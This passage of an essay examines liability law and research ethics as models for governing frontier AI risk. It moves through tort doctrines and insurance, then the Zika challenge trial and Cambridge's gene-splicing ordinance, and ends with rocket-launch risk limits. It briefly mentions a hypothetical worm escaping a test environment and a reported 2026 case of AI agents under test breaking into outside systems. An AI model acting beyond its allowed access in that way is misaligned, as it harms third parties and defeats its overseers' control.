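A company has a stronger defence if the injured person chose to take the risk. Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, someone who knows of a danger and voluntarily accepts it may be unable to recover damages if it injures her. In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), a man broke his kneecap on a fairground ride whose moving belt threw people off their feet. The New York Court of Appeals rejected his claim because he had watched others fall and falling was the point of the ride.

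The doctrine is a defence based on consent, so it covers only risks that the victim knew about and was free to refuse. Drivers on a freeway know that another car may hit them, but Lilly Gray had no way to know that her fuel tank could rupture at 21 miles per hour.

A frontier developer might persuade a court that a business customer who read detailed warnings had accepted some of the risk of using a model, but it could not argue this about a hospital whose computers a stranger attacked with the model's help. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that companies owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. A contract can sometimes limit that duty towards the people who sign it, but the duty exists without one, so terms of service give a developer little protection against claims by outsiders.

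### A cement plant and its neighbours

Ford hoped that the accidents in the Pinto cases would be rare, but Atlantic Cement knew that it was harming its neighbours every day. Its plant near Albany sent dirt, smoke and vibrations onto their land. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), the New York Court of Appeals had to decide what remedy to give seven property owners. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there. The trial court had estimated the owners' total permanent loss at $185,000.

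Under New York's established rule, owners who proved substantial continuing damage would get an injunction, an order to stop the pollution, however much it cost the polluter. In an earlier case, the same court had ordered a pulp mill worth more than $1 million to stop polluting a farmer's stream, although his loss was small. Applying the rule here would have closed the cement plant at once.

The judges considered giving the company 18 months to find a cleaner method but decided against it, because progress depended on research across the whole cement industry and they doubted that a court would close the plant when the time ran out. Instead they ordered an injunction that would end once the company paid permanent damages. The trial court could keep the figure of $185,000 or revise it. The payment would cover all past and future harm to the land, so neither the owners nor anyone who later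 bought from them could sue again.

An economist might ask why the two sides didn't make a deal. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase showed that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, the parties would reach the same efficient outcome whoever held the right. Suppose closing the plant would cost the company $45 million. If the neighbours had the right to stop the pollution, any payment between $185,000 and $45 million would leave both sides better off, so the neighbours would sell their permission and the plant would stay open. If the company had the right to pollute, it would refuse the neighbours' offer of at most $185,000 to stop, and the plant would still stay open.

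The same reasoning applies to a filter that cost $100,000 and removed all the dust. The company would install it if it otherwise had to buy the neighbours' permission to pollute, and the neighbours would pay for it if the company had the right to pollute. Who holds the right still matters a great deal to the people involved, because it determines who pays.

Coase knew that real bargaining is expensive, and the Albany case shows one reason. Any of the seven owners could have refused to settle and demanded most of the $45 million. The court recognised that the threat of closure would pressure the company to pay. A frontier developer would face a far worse version of this problem, because it would have to bargain with everyone its model might endanger and could not identify most of them beforehand.

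Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed named the two remedies in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take something must first agree on a price with its owner. Under a liability rule, they can take it without the owner's consent and pay an amount that a court sets. A homeowner is protected by a property rule against someone who wants to buy the house, but only by a liability rule against a careless driver who hits it.

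The old New York injunction was a property rule, and the decision against the seven owners replaced it with a liability rule. Of the four grounds for imposing a risk, a property rule requires consent, while a liability rule allows compensation instead. The change stops an owner from holding out for too much, but an owner who would not have sold for $185,000, or at all, has to accept what the court thinks fair.

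Judge Jasen dissented, objecting that the majority was "licensing a continuing wrong". In his view, the company could now harm its neighbours for a fee and, once it had paid, would have no reason to reduce the dust. The majority thought the prospect of paying damages would encourage cement companies to look for cleaner methods. That may be true of companies that have not yet had to pay, but Jasen was right about Atlantic Cement, which would owe these owners nothing more even if it never reduced the dust.

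Jasen also questioned a private company's authority to impose a permanent burden on its neighbours' land. A government may take land for public use if it pays the owner, but he saw no public benefit in the plant that could justify the burden. His objection was partly about public authorisation, because the company had harmed its neighbours and so obtained a right over their land that normally only the state can force people to sell. He also noted that fine dust damages health well beyond the adjoining properties. The majority replied that its ruling did not prevent public agencies from acting, but the ruling gave nothing to people outside the lawsuit.

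### Strict liability for residual risk

Negligence is also a liability rule, but a company pays under it only if it failed to take reasonable care. Otherwise, the victims bear the residual risk that someone inside the company signed off on.

Strict liability moves this cost to the company, which must pay for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. In the billing example, the company would still decline the $500,000 fix, but it would have to pay the shops an average of $200,000 a year. It would also have to consider whether the system was worth running at all. Of the rules that courts apply, strict liability comes closest to the original example, in which the company that accepted the risk also bore it.

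American courts reserve strict liability for a few activities, including those they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with explosives. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is. Frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, because few companies do it and the possible harm is great. But courts rarely add to the list, and they usually refuse to apply strict liability to a manufacturer that has sold or otherwise given up control of a dangerous object.

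Negligence law might already cover some AI accidents. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a developer whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They think the developer could plausibly be liable if its precautions were inadequate. It is harder to hold a developer liable when a stranger misuses its model, because courts may excuse a company if the misuse was unforeseeable. Some courts have shielded gun makers even from liability for misuse that anyone could foresee. AI companies would struggle to call the misuse of their models unforeseeable, because they have publicly warned about it.

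Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the law should go further and treat training and releasing advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, so that developers pay for harm even without proof that they were careless. He also wants lawmakers to require liability insurance, and he proposes a new use of punitive damages to address the risk of disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

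Strict liability for AI developers gained support in 2026 after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' systems. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compares advanced models with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected however carefully people use it. Developers themselves say their safeguards are imperfect. Under strict liability, juries would also not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. By October, Kahn (2026) had reported growing interest in the doctrine in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies to take safety seriously*. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

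Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities fits AI awkwardly. Courts have traditionally identified these activities by their risk of physical harm, such as injury or property damage, but many AI incidents involve stolen data or lost money. He thinks that courts might stretch the doctrine and that state legislatures could act without waiting for them.

Kahn notes other objections, including that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A developer that gives a model away has no sales from which to pay damages, and it cannot withdraw the model from someone who misuses it. Supporters could answer that these are reasons to think harder before releasing a dangerous model, but without a threshold, the rule would also burden people who share fairly harmless ones. Kahn is also concerned that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses. A developer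 that is liable for what a customer does with its model may prefer to do the customer's work itself, because it would have more control.

Strict liability could also discourage useful releases, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model caused but receive only part of the benefit. Much of the value of a new drug, for example, goes to patients. But most industries have to pay for the damage they cause, even though they also create benefits that nobody pays them for. If society wants more of a beneficial technology, it can subsidise it openly rather than make accident victims bear the cost.

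Even under strict liability, a victim must show that the developer's model caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to steal a woman's bank login. She may never learn that the criminal used AI, let alone which model. A developer that expects to escape most such claims will spend too little on preventing the harm.

### When the harm is larger than the company

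Liability also fails when a company cannot pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. A $1 billion safeguard would remove the risk.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose | $5 trillion | $100 billion |
| Chance of the loss | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected loss | $5 billion | $100 million |
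| Cost of the safeguard | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Net result of buying it | $4 billion gain | $900 million loss |

The safeguard is worth buying for society but not for the company. The Hand formula requires it, since it costs $1 billion and the expected harm is $5 billion, and strict liability would make the company pay for the harm without proof of negligence. Neither rule gives the company a financial reason to buy the safeguard, because a court cannot collect more than $100 billion from it. That limit means the company has no financial reason to spend more than $100 million on safety, which is a fiftieth of the expected harm to everyone else.

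Bankruptcy also makes the company indifferent to how bad a disaster becomes, because once the damage exceeds $100 billion, a further trillion costs its shareholders nothing. A much richer company would behave better, but it would have to be worth $1 trillion just to break even on the safeguard. And if the disaster killed most people, there might be no court left to award damages.

Weil proposes to address this problem by making companies pay punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. Suppose the same model also has a 10% chance of causing a related accident with $50 million of damage. If a court added $50 billion in punitive damages, the expected bill would be $5 billion, equal to the expected cost of the disaster, and the company could pay it. The company would now want to buy the safeguard if it also prevented the smaller accident.

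The scheme depends on such warnings being fairly likely. If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance of happening, the punitive award would have to be $500 billion, which the company could not pay. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never occurred. The punitive award in the example is 1,000 times the damage, but the trial judge in Grimshaw's case thought 44 times was too much. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional.

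Jurors might not apply such a formula anyway. Viscusi found in *Punitive Damages* that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards. Judges could set the awards instead, but MacCoun points to studies in which professional judges also showed hindsight bias.

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay for damage, as it does for American rocket launches. An insurer that expected to pay for accidents would charge a careless developer a higher premium, giving the developer a reason to improve before anything went wrong. In the example, however, the company's own assets and its insurance would together have to cover $1 trillion of damage to make the $1 billion safeguard worth buying, so it would need $900 billion of insurance. The insurer would also have to recognise the safeguard and reduce the premium accordingly,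 with no past disasters from which to estimate the risk. If it could not tell careful developers from careless ones, insurance could even make developers less careful.

Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear operators at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The Act helps victims receive money quickly when an accident's damages fall within the cap, but it does nothing to reduce the harm of a larger accident, and the public bears any losses above the cap.

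At least Congress, which answers to many of the people exposed, set that limit. A developer worth $100 billion that risks $5 trillion of damage also has a limit on what it would pay, but only because it would run out of money. Nobody who would bear the remaining $4.9 trillion has agreed to do so.

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Trout and colleagues argue that ordinary lawsuits are too slow and usually end in settlements drafted by lawyers, so experts never investigate what went wrong. Developers who had to pay for each other's accidents would have the knowledge and the motive to look closely at each other's work.

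A mutual still could not cover the disaster in the example. Ten companies worth $100 billion each would have to pledge everything they owned to reach $1 trillion. Its members would also share an interest in standards that were not too expensive, and competitors who agree on how much safety to provide may agree on too little. The people at risk would have no vote unless a law or the mutual's rules gave them one, so the mutual's approval would not give a developer any new authority to accept risks for them.

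The shared research may be the more useful part of the plan. If ten developers had models with the same risk and one $1 billion safeguard worked for all of them, each would need to contribute only $100 million. Each company would save exactly that much in expected liability, so any reduction in its insurance premium beyond that amount would give it a financial reason to pay.

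## Research that endangers bystanders: a Zika trial and a city's vote on gene splicing

Courts usually examine a risk after someone has been harmed, but medical researchers need approval before they begin. They usually also need the consent of every person they experiment on. Few fields take consent as seriously, yet research rules barely cover people outside a study whom it could harm. Writers on medical ethics call these third parties bystanders.

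In 2016, a proposal to infect volunteers with the Zika virus led US health officials to ask what researchers owe to bystanders. In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had faced a similar problem with genetic research and asked a group of residents to study it. Some critics of AI companies now argue that releasing a frontier model is also an experiment on the whole public.

### Who counts as a subject

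The modern consent rule began with the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. In 1947, the judges set out ten principles, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first opens: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." Subjects must also know enough about the experiment to decide and be free to leave it.

From 1932 to 1972, the U.S. Public Health Service studied hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them or telling them what they had. A national commission responded with the Belmont Report (1979), which set out three principles. Respect for persons requires informed and voluntary consent. Beneficence requires researchers to limit harm and weigh it against the benefits, and justice requires them to distribute the burdens of research fairly.

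The Common Rule, a regulation that most federal research agencies adopted in 1991, turned these principles into a procedure. Before a study begins, an institutional review board, usually a committee at a university or hospital, must approve it. The board checks that the researchers will seek consent, that they have minimised the risks to subjects, and that those risks are reasonable given the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

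All of this depends on who counts as a subject. Under the Common Rule, a subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, by interacting with them or by using their identifiable private records or samples. Suppose a man joins a study, catches the disease and infects his wife. If the researchers collect no information about her, she isn't a subject, even if she becomes sicker than he does. The board then has no duty under the rule to ask whether she agreed.

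Some protections cover particular kinds of bystanders, and many researchers look after bystanders even when no rule requires it. But no official is responsible for making sure that bystanders are protected. Seema Shah, a bioethicist who had chaired an expert panel on the Zika proposal, said in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, "The problem is that no one is on the hook".

This system also relies heavily on consent, because US rules set no upper limit on the risk that a competent adult may agree to. The Nuremberg Code did set one, ruling out experiments that researchers expected to kill or disable people, "except, perhaps," where the doctors running them were subjects too. Palacios and Shah (2019) say in *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* that the judges added the exception to avoid condemning Walter Reed's yellow fever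 experiments of the early 1900s, in which members of his own team took part and one died.

Palacios and Shah doubt that sharing a danger entitles a researcher to expose anyone else to it, since she may overrate the importance of her own work. The codes in wide use today have not adopted the exception for researchers who share the risk. An AI executive who points out that a catastrophe would kill him too is relying on much the same reasoning as that exception, and he may also overrate the importance of his work.

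### The proposal to infect volunteers with Zika

Most people who catch Zika have a mild illness or no symptoms, but the virus can damage a fetus's developing brain. In a US registry of more than 400 pregnancies, 6% of infected women had a baby or fetus with birth defects, rising to 11% among those exposed in the first three months of pregnancy. A Brazilian study found abnormalities in 42% of cases overall and 55% of those exposed in the first three months.

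Brazil's Zika epidemic began in 2015, when no vaccine existed. In 2016, researchers proposed a human challenge trial, in which scientists deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine without waiting for natural infections. The volunteers would be healthy Americans, confined to a clinic for about two weeks. Two government bodies that might pay for the trial, the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), wanted ethical advice first. An independent panel of nine, chaired by Shah, reported in February 2017.

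Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* that such a trial could be ethical in principle but should not go ahead yet. They worried more about bystanders than about volunteers. The most serious known danger to volunteers was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and follows roughly one or two in every 10,000 Zika infections. Though much remained uncertain, they thought the known risks to volunteers were similar to those of early drug trials on healthy people, and that a large enough benefit to society could justify them.

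The panel set a much stricter criterion for bystanders, holding that risks to them "are only reasonable if they can be reduced to near-zero", because bystanders generally cannot know about the danger, protect themselves or consent. A large benefit to society therefore couldn't justify exposing them to a substantial risk, though it could justify exposing volunteers to one.

In 2017, nobody could show that a Zika trial would meet this standard. One woman had caught the virus from her partner more than a month after he fell ill. Researchers had found the virus in semen 93 days after infection, and traces of its genetic material after about six months. Most challenge trials confine people for no more than ten days, so a male volunteer could have gone home feeling well and infected a pregnant woman who had never heard of the study.

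The panel suggested enrolling only women, even though the virus harms fetuses. A female volunteer could take a pregnancy test, use contraception and decide for herself whether to accept the remaining risk. If a man volunteered, the person who might become pregnant would be outside the study. Men also seemed more likely than women to pass the virus on through sex.

The panel took the "near-zero" standard from other challenge trials, in which researchers had isolated volunteers with malaria or dengue until they tested negative. The standard is less precise than the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. The panel gave no figure, so a later team and its reviewers would have to decide what level of risk counted as near-zero.

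Shah and colleagues also wanted outside experts to assess the risks shortly before any trial, and researchers to test whether volunteers understood them. A volunteer could withdraw from data collection at any time but might still have to stay in the clinic to avoid infecting others. The panel said sponsors should buy insurance to cover the care and financial losses of both volunteers and infected bystanders. This would have gone well beyond US rules, which don't require sponsors to compensate even injured volunteers. The panel did not settle what a family should receive if a child was born with brain damage.

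The researchers would also have to consult people living near the clinic early enough for their views to change the trial's design. The trial also had to be worth doing, and the panel rejected a study meant only to learn about the virus, since researchers could learn much of the same from animal studies and from observing patients. It thought the best reason for a trial would be that vaccine developers could no longer find enough natural infections to test their products, which wasn't yet true.

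### How the trial went ahead

It became true within a year, as the epidemic faded and scientists learned more about how long people stay infectious. Anna Durbin's team at Johns Hopkins University then ran a trial funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NIAID's parent agency. NIAID's *Evaluation of Two Zika Viruses for Use in Controlled Human Infection Models* lists the rules for volunteers.

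| | The panel's position in 2017 | The later trial |
|---|---|---|
| How long a person can infect others | Unknown, possibly six months | About 30 days |
| Confinement | Until tests for the virus are negative | At least nine days, and until free of the virus |
| Volunteers | Perhaps women only | Women first, then men |
| Contraception | Preferably long-acting, plus condoms | Any reliable method for women who could conceive, plus condoms for 56 days (women) or 90 days (men) |
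| Need for the trial | Field trials still possible | Too few natural infections for a field trial |

Durbin's team gave the Zika virus to 20 women and a placebo to eight others. All 20 women given the virus became infected and had mild illness, according to Healio's *Researchers infect women with Zika virus to help find a vaccine* (2023). Reuters' *Scientists infect volunteers with Zika in hunt for vaccines, treatments* reported that US regulators and the World Health Organization had judged the method safe and scientifically important. By 2025, the team had also studied men, and *Human challenge models for vaccine development* (2025) described both strains of the virus as well tolerated.

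The trial followed much, but not all, of the panel's advice. For example, it accepted contraceptive pills, which fail more often than the implants and intrauterine devices the panel preferred. The entry rules also didn't require a volunteer's sexual partner to consent, or even to know about the trial. Confinement and contraception were supposed to make the risk so small that the partner's consent was unnecessary.

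Durbin thought the panel had worried too much about sexual transmission. In IRB Advisor's interview *Researcher: Human Infection Trials for Zika Could Be Safely Performed*, she said that more than 40,000 travel-associated infections had led to only about 40 sexual ones, or one in 1,000. At that rate, if 20 volunteers had gone home while still infectious and taken no precautions, the chance that at least one would infect a partner would have been about 2%, and confinement would have made it much lower.

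Durbin's total of 40,000 cases in travellers may be too high. Healio cites a count of just over 41,000 US cases in 2016, most of them in US territories, where mosquitoes were spreading the virus. If only 5,000 of Durbin's cases were in travellers, the rate would be eight in 1,000 and the chance for 20 volunteers about 15%. Doctors also miss many infections that cause no symptoms. It was therefore sensible to keep volunteers in the clinic rather than rely on the low historical rate.

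### Tests for bystander risk

The panel had little earlier work to draw on. Jonathan Kimmelman, a member, had written one of the first articles on the subject, *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders*, in 2005. He pointed out that some studies could harm people who were not taking part, and that research rules barely covered this risk. For instance, a patient given an animal organ might pass a new infection to their family.

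*Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, *Science*, 2018), which most of the panel wrote after the Zika report, proposes a permanent review procedure. Funding agencies would check research proposals for two warning signs. One is a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves. The other is a disputed risk combined with a benefit to society that depends heavily on circumstances, as the Zika trial's did on the course of the epidemic. Proposals with both signs would go to a small group drawn from a national list of scientists, doctors, ethicists and patient representatives, and the group would publish its opinion.

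This would make someone accountable, but it would also leave agencies that want the research done to spot dangerous proposals, much as NASA's head speaks for people living under the path of a NASA rocket. A public agency at least has to answer for its choices, and a published opinion gives outsiders something to criticise. When an AI company funds its own model, there may be no funding agency that could refer it to anyone.

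Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University, developed a more modest test for HIV studies in which patients stop taking their drugs so that researchers can see whether an experimental cure is controlling the virus. If it isn't, the patients can become infectious again. *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* (Eyal and Deeks, 2019) introduced a group of articles that included a case in which a participant's sexual partner became infected. Partners usually aren't told about the risk, and the studies offer them no direct medical benefit.

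In *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies*, Eyal (2019) proposes a "low-hanging fruit" approach, under which researchers must adopt a measure if it substantially protects bystanders, takes little time, effort and money, and doesn't otherwise wrong anyone, such as by invading a participant's privacy. He intends this as a provisional rule until philosophers agree on what bystanders deserve.

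Even this modest test would require researchers to do more than they do now. They should turn away volunteers who say that their partner won't use condoms or preventive drugs. They should offer those drugs to partners they can reach, and plan how to help anyone who becomes infected. Partners in stable relationships should be able to veto the volunteer's participation, which is practical because early trials are small. Casual partners would have no veto, since researchers usually can't contact them.

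Eyal's test is easy to apply, and AI developers could use it now to identify cheap safeguards they have neglected. But it doesn't set a point at which research must stop. If every effective protection is expensive, researchers can reject them all and still pass, whereas the Zika panel's near-zero standard would stop the study.

### Emergency research and public consultation

The casual partners Eyal describes can't consent because nobody knows who they will be. Emergency doctors have a similar problem when they want to test a treatment for people who arrive unconscious. They can't ask for consent in advance because they don't know who will be in a car crash next month, and the patients can't give it once they arrive.

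In 1996, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created an exception for such research (21 CFR 50.24). It applies only if the patients are in a life-threatening situation, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the researchers couldn't feasibly do the study without the exception. Patients must also stand to benefit directly. The researchers must try to reach a relative or legal representative if there is time, and a relative who is available must have the chance to object.

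Before the study starts, researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where they will run it and from which the patients will come. They must publicly disclose their plans, including the risks and expected benefits, and publish the results afterwards.

One trial under this exception tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute, on more than 700 badly injured Americans between 2003 and 2006. Residents could refuse to take part by wearing a special bracelet, but this worked only for those who had heard about the trial and kept the bracelet on. About 13% of the patients given PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with about 10% of the others, and the FDA never approved the product.

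Consultation of this kind is not consent, because the representatives have no vote and a review board can approve the study after hearing that some residents oppose it. Nor can people who attend a public meeting consent for neighbours who stayed at home. Consultation can still expose a bad plan, and a board that hears strong opposition may change the study or refuse it.

The exception is also a poor model for bystanders, because it requires a prospect of direct benefit to the patients in the trial. An unconscious patient might reasonably accept an experimental treatment if the usual one was likely to fail. A Zika volunteer's partner has no such reason to accept an infection, and a hospital gains nothing from an AI-assisted attack, even if its doctors use AI.

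### Cambridge votes on gene splicing

Researchers can consult the public and still leave the decision to themselves and their reviewers. In Cambridge, an elected council decided a dispute over recombinant DNA, or gene splicing, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms, often by putting a foreign gene into a bacterium. Scientists themselves had warned that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease.

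On 23 June 1976, the NIH published safety guidelines that graded laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. The same day, Cambridge's city council held the first of two crowded hearings, prompted by Harvard University's plan for a special laboratory. In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, Mayor Alfred Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning scientific abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople.

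On 7 July, the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Safer gene splicing could continue. The council later extended the moratorium, which lasted seven months in all, and asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board.

In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected a board of scientists. They would understand the subject, but they were the people having the argument, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He also rejected a board of supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens, because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He instead chose nine residents, including a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor, a hospital board's secretary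 and a member of a neighbourhood committee. Two were doctors, one a specialist in infectious disease, but the board had no geneticist.

The board could hire consultants, request laboratory plans, get reports from Harvard's and MIT's own safety committees, and take questions from residents. After studying the dispute for nearly four months, it recommended that the work continue with extra safeguards. The board wrote in its report that the search for knowledge couldn't justify a risk to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

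Vellucci still wanted a ban. In January 1977, he asked for another 90 days and got 30, as Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*. His amendment to prohibit the research failed in February. He then voted for the ordinance, which passed nine to nothing.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city and added conditions. P3 experiments had to use specially weakened host organisms. Laboratories had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics, monitor workers for signs that the organisms had survived inside them, and report unusual illnesses to the city. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member approved by the city's health board. A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories. Violations could cost $200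 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

The ordinance also banned experiments more dangerous than those it regulated. If the NIH later relaxed its classification of an experiment, the city's committee had to approve that experiment separately. Cambridge therefore kept some control over the standard for acceptable risk as well as over individual projects.

The city's vote was much stronger public authorisation than a federal official's signature on a computer system. The people nearest the laboratories elected the council, the arguments took place in public, and the work stopped while residents examined it. Residents who objected to the result could try to vote the councillors out. But the vote wasn't individual consent, because residents who wanted a total ban had to live near the laboratories or move.

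Cambridge could also make this decision only for itself. An escaped bacterium could have crossed the river to Boston, whose residents had no vote, and a university could have moved its riskiest experiments to a town without an ordinance. Both problems are worse for a frontier model, because it can reach people in every country on the day of its release and its developer may be able to choose among many governments' rules.

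The feared epidemics never came. Cambridge Day, a local news site, credits the debate with leading to the city's biotechnology boom. It is hard to know how much the ordinance contributed, but it didn't drive the industry away. The good outcome doesn't prove that the halt was unnecessary, because nobody in 1976 could have been sure of it.

### Is releasing a model an experiment on the public?

In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering projects as social experiments, because engineers can't know exactly how a bridge or a chemical plant will perform until people depend on it. They concluded that engineers must obtain something like informed consent from the public, as doctors must from their subjects.

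The argument can be applied to AI because developers can't fully predict what a new model will do or how people will misuse it, and they learn part of the answer by releasing it. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) called learning from real-world use a critical part of making AI systems safe. The people who might be harmed can't leave this experiment, because refusing to use a chatbot doesn't protect anyone from a criminal who uses one. Testing can also put bystanders at risk without any release, as when agents that OpenAI was testing in 2026 reached outside systems.

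Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further, arguing in interviews that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be an unethical experiment on all of humanity. In his view, people couldn't consent to it even if asked, because consent has to be informed and nobody can explain or predict what such a system would do. His argument applies less well to existing models, whose developers can at least describe many of the dangers and estimate some of them.

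AI companies can reply that they sell products and don't conduct research. In January 2023, Rob Morris, a co-founder of the mental health service Koko, revealed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to help write supportive messages to about 4,000 people. When critics asked about consent, he made a similar argument, saying that the work was exempt from the usual requirements.

This reply is often legally correct. The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts or pays for, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that releases a model to earn money usually meets neither condition. Writing about websites, the legal scholar and bioethicist Michelle Meyer has also warned that people object more to a company that compares two versions of a service than to one that imposes an untested version on everybody. If calling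 a release an experiment brought extra duties, a developer might avoid them by studying the release's effects less carefully.

But the legal category doesn't change the danger to outsiders. A hospital whose computers go down suffers the same harm whether the attacker used a product or a research prototype. The reply explains why review boards have no authority over most AI releases, but it doesn't give the developer any authority of its own.

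Another reply is that individual consent would be unworkable. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that consent in medicine gives each patient a veto, and that it is unrealistic to give one to everyone an engineering project might affect. With such a veto, one resident could have stopped gene splicing in Cambridge for good, and one person anywhere could stop every frontier model. Rocket passengers can sign a form because there are only a few of them. The same problem comes up again with physicists who accepted a risk for the whole world.

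Hansson's objection defeats a demand for unanimous consent, but most critics of AI companies ask for less. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and "strong public buy-in". In 2016, Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, proposed a fuller set of conditions for experimental technologies. They include approval by democratically legitimate bodies, a way for those affected to influence or stop the experiment, and compensation for irreversible harm. Cambridge met the first two of these fairly well.

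Defenders of AI also point out that the public benefits from it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress decades of progress in biology and medicine into a few years. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will die of ageing or disease if medicine doesn't improve.

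That is a serious argument for taking some risk, and it means people can also die because of delay. But a surgeon who believes an operation is worthwhile still has to ask the patient, and some patients refuse. The Zika panel faced the same conflict on a smaller scale. A vaccine might have spared many children from brain damage, but the panel wouldn't let researchers expose bystanders to more than a near-zero risk to get one sooner.

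A developer could answer that near-zero risk is impossible for a technology that a billion people use, and that society accepts far greater risks from cars. But legislatures license drivers, set speed limits and require insurance. In Cambridge, too, the universities had to wait for the council's vote, however confident they were in the medical benefits that supporters of gene splicing promised.

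## Rocket launches: a public limit, informed passengers and compulsory insurance

Cambridge's councillors let gene splicing continue without deciding how large a risk residents should accept. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, limits the public's risk in advance. A company may launch only if it expects that 10,000 such launches would kill or seriously injure, on average, no more than one member of the public. No such limit applies to passengers, but they must sign a statement that they understand the danger. The company must also insure itself against claims from third parties.

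### A different rule for each group

Under a 1984 law, companies need a federal licence to launch from the United States, and American companies need one wherever they launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the FAA allows some risk to the public but aims to keep it to a small fraction of the risks people accept every day, such as the risk cars pose to pedestrians. eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, the online text of the federal rules, gives the limits for each launch.

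| People at risk | Limit for the whole group | Limit for each person | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1 expected casualty in 10,000 launches | 1 in a million | Not required |
| Workers at neighbouring launch operations | 2 expected casualties in 10,000 launches | 1 in 100,000 | Not required |
| People in aircraft | 1-in-a-million chance that dangerous debris hits an aircraft | None | Not required |
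| Passengers on the rocket | None | None | Required in writing |

A casualty is a death or a serious injury. The group limit stops a company from spreading a tiny risk across a large city, while the individual limit protects the few people who live close to the launch pad.

A mission director inside the company still gives each launch its final approval. Each launch also has a safety official, who can examine any part of the operation and take concerns directly to the director. The director has much the same job as the head of billing in the earlier example, except that a public agency has set the criterion she must apply and her company can't loosen it.

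### Calculating expected casualties

To find the expected number of casualties, engineers list the ways a flight could fail. For each failure, they multiply its probability (p) by the area of ground on which debris would kill or seriously injure someone (A) and by the number of people per square kilometre there (D). They then add up the results:

expected casualties = sum of (p × A × D)

Suppose a rocket takes off from a coast where 20 people live near the pad, then flies over the sea and past an island with 1,000 residents.

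| Failure | Probability | Debris area | People per km² | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the launch pad | 1 in 50 | 0.005 km² | 0.4 | 0.000040 |
| Over the open sea | 3 in 100 | 0.01 km² | 0.01 | 0.000003 |
| Over the island | 1 in 2,000 | 0.01 km² | 10 | 0.000050 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.000093** |

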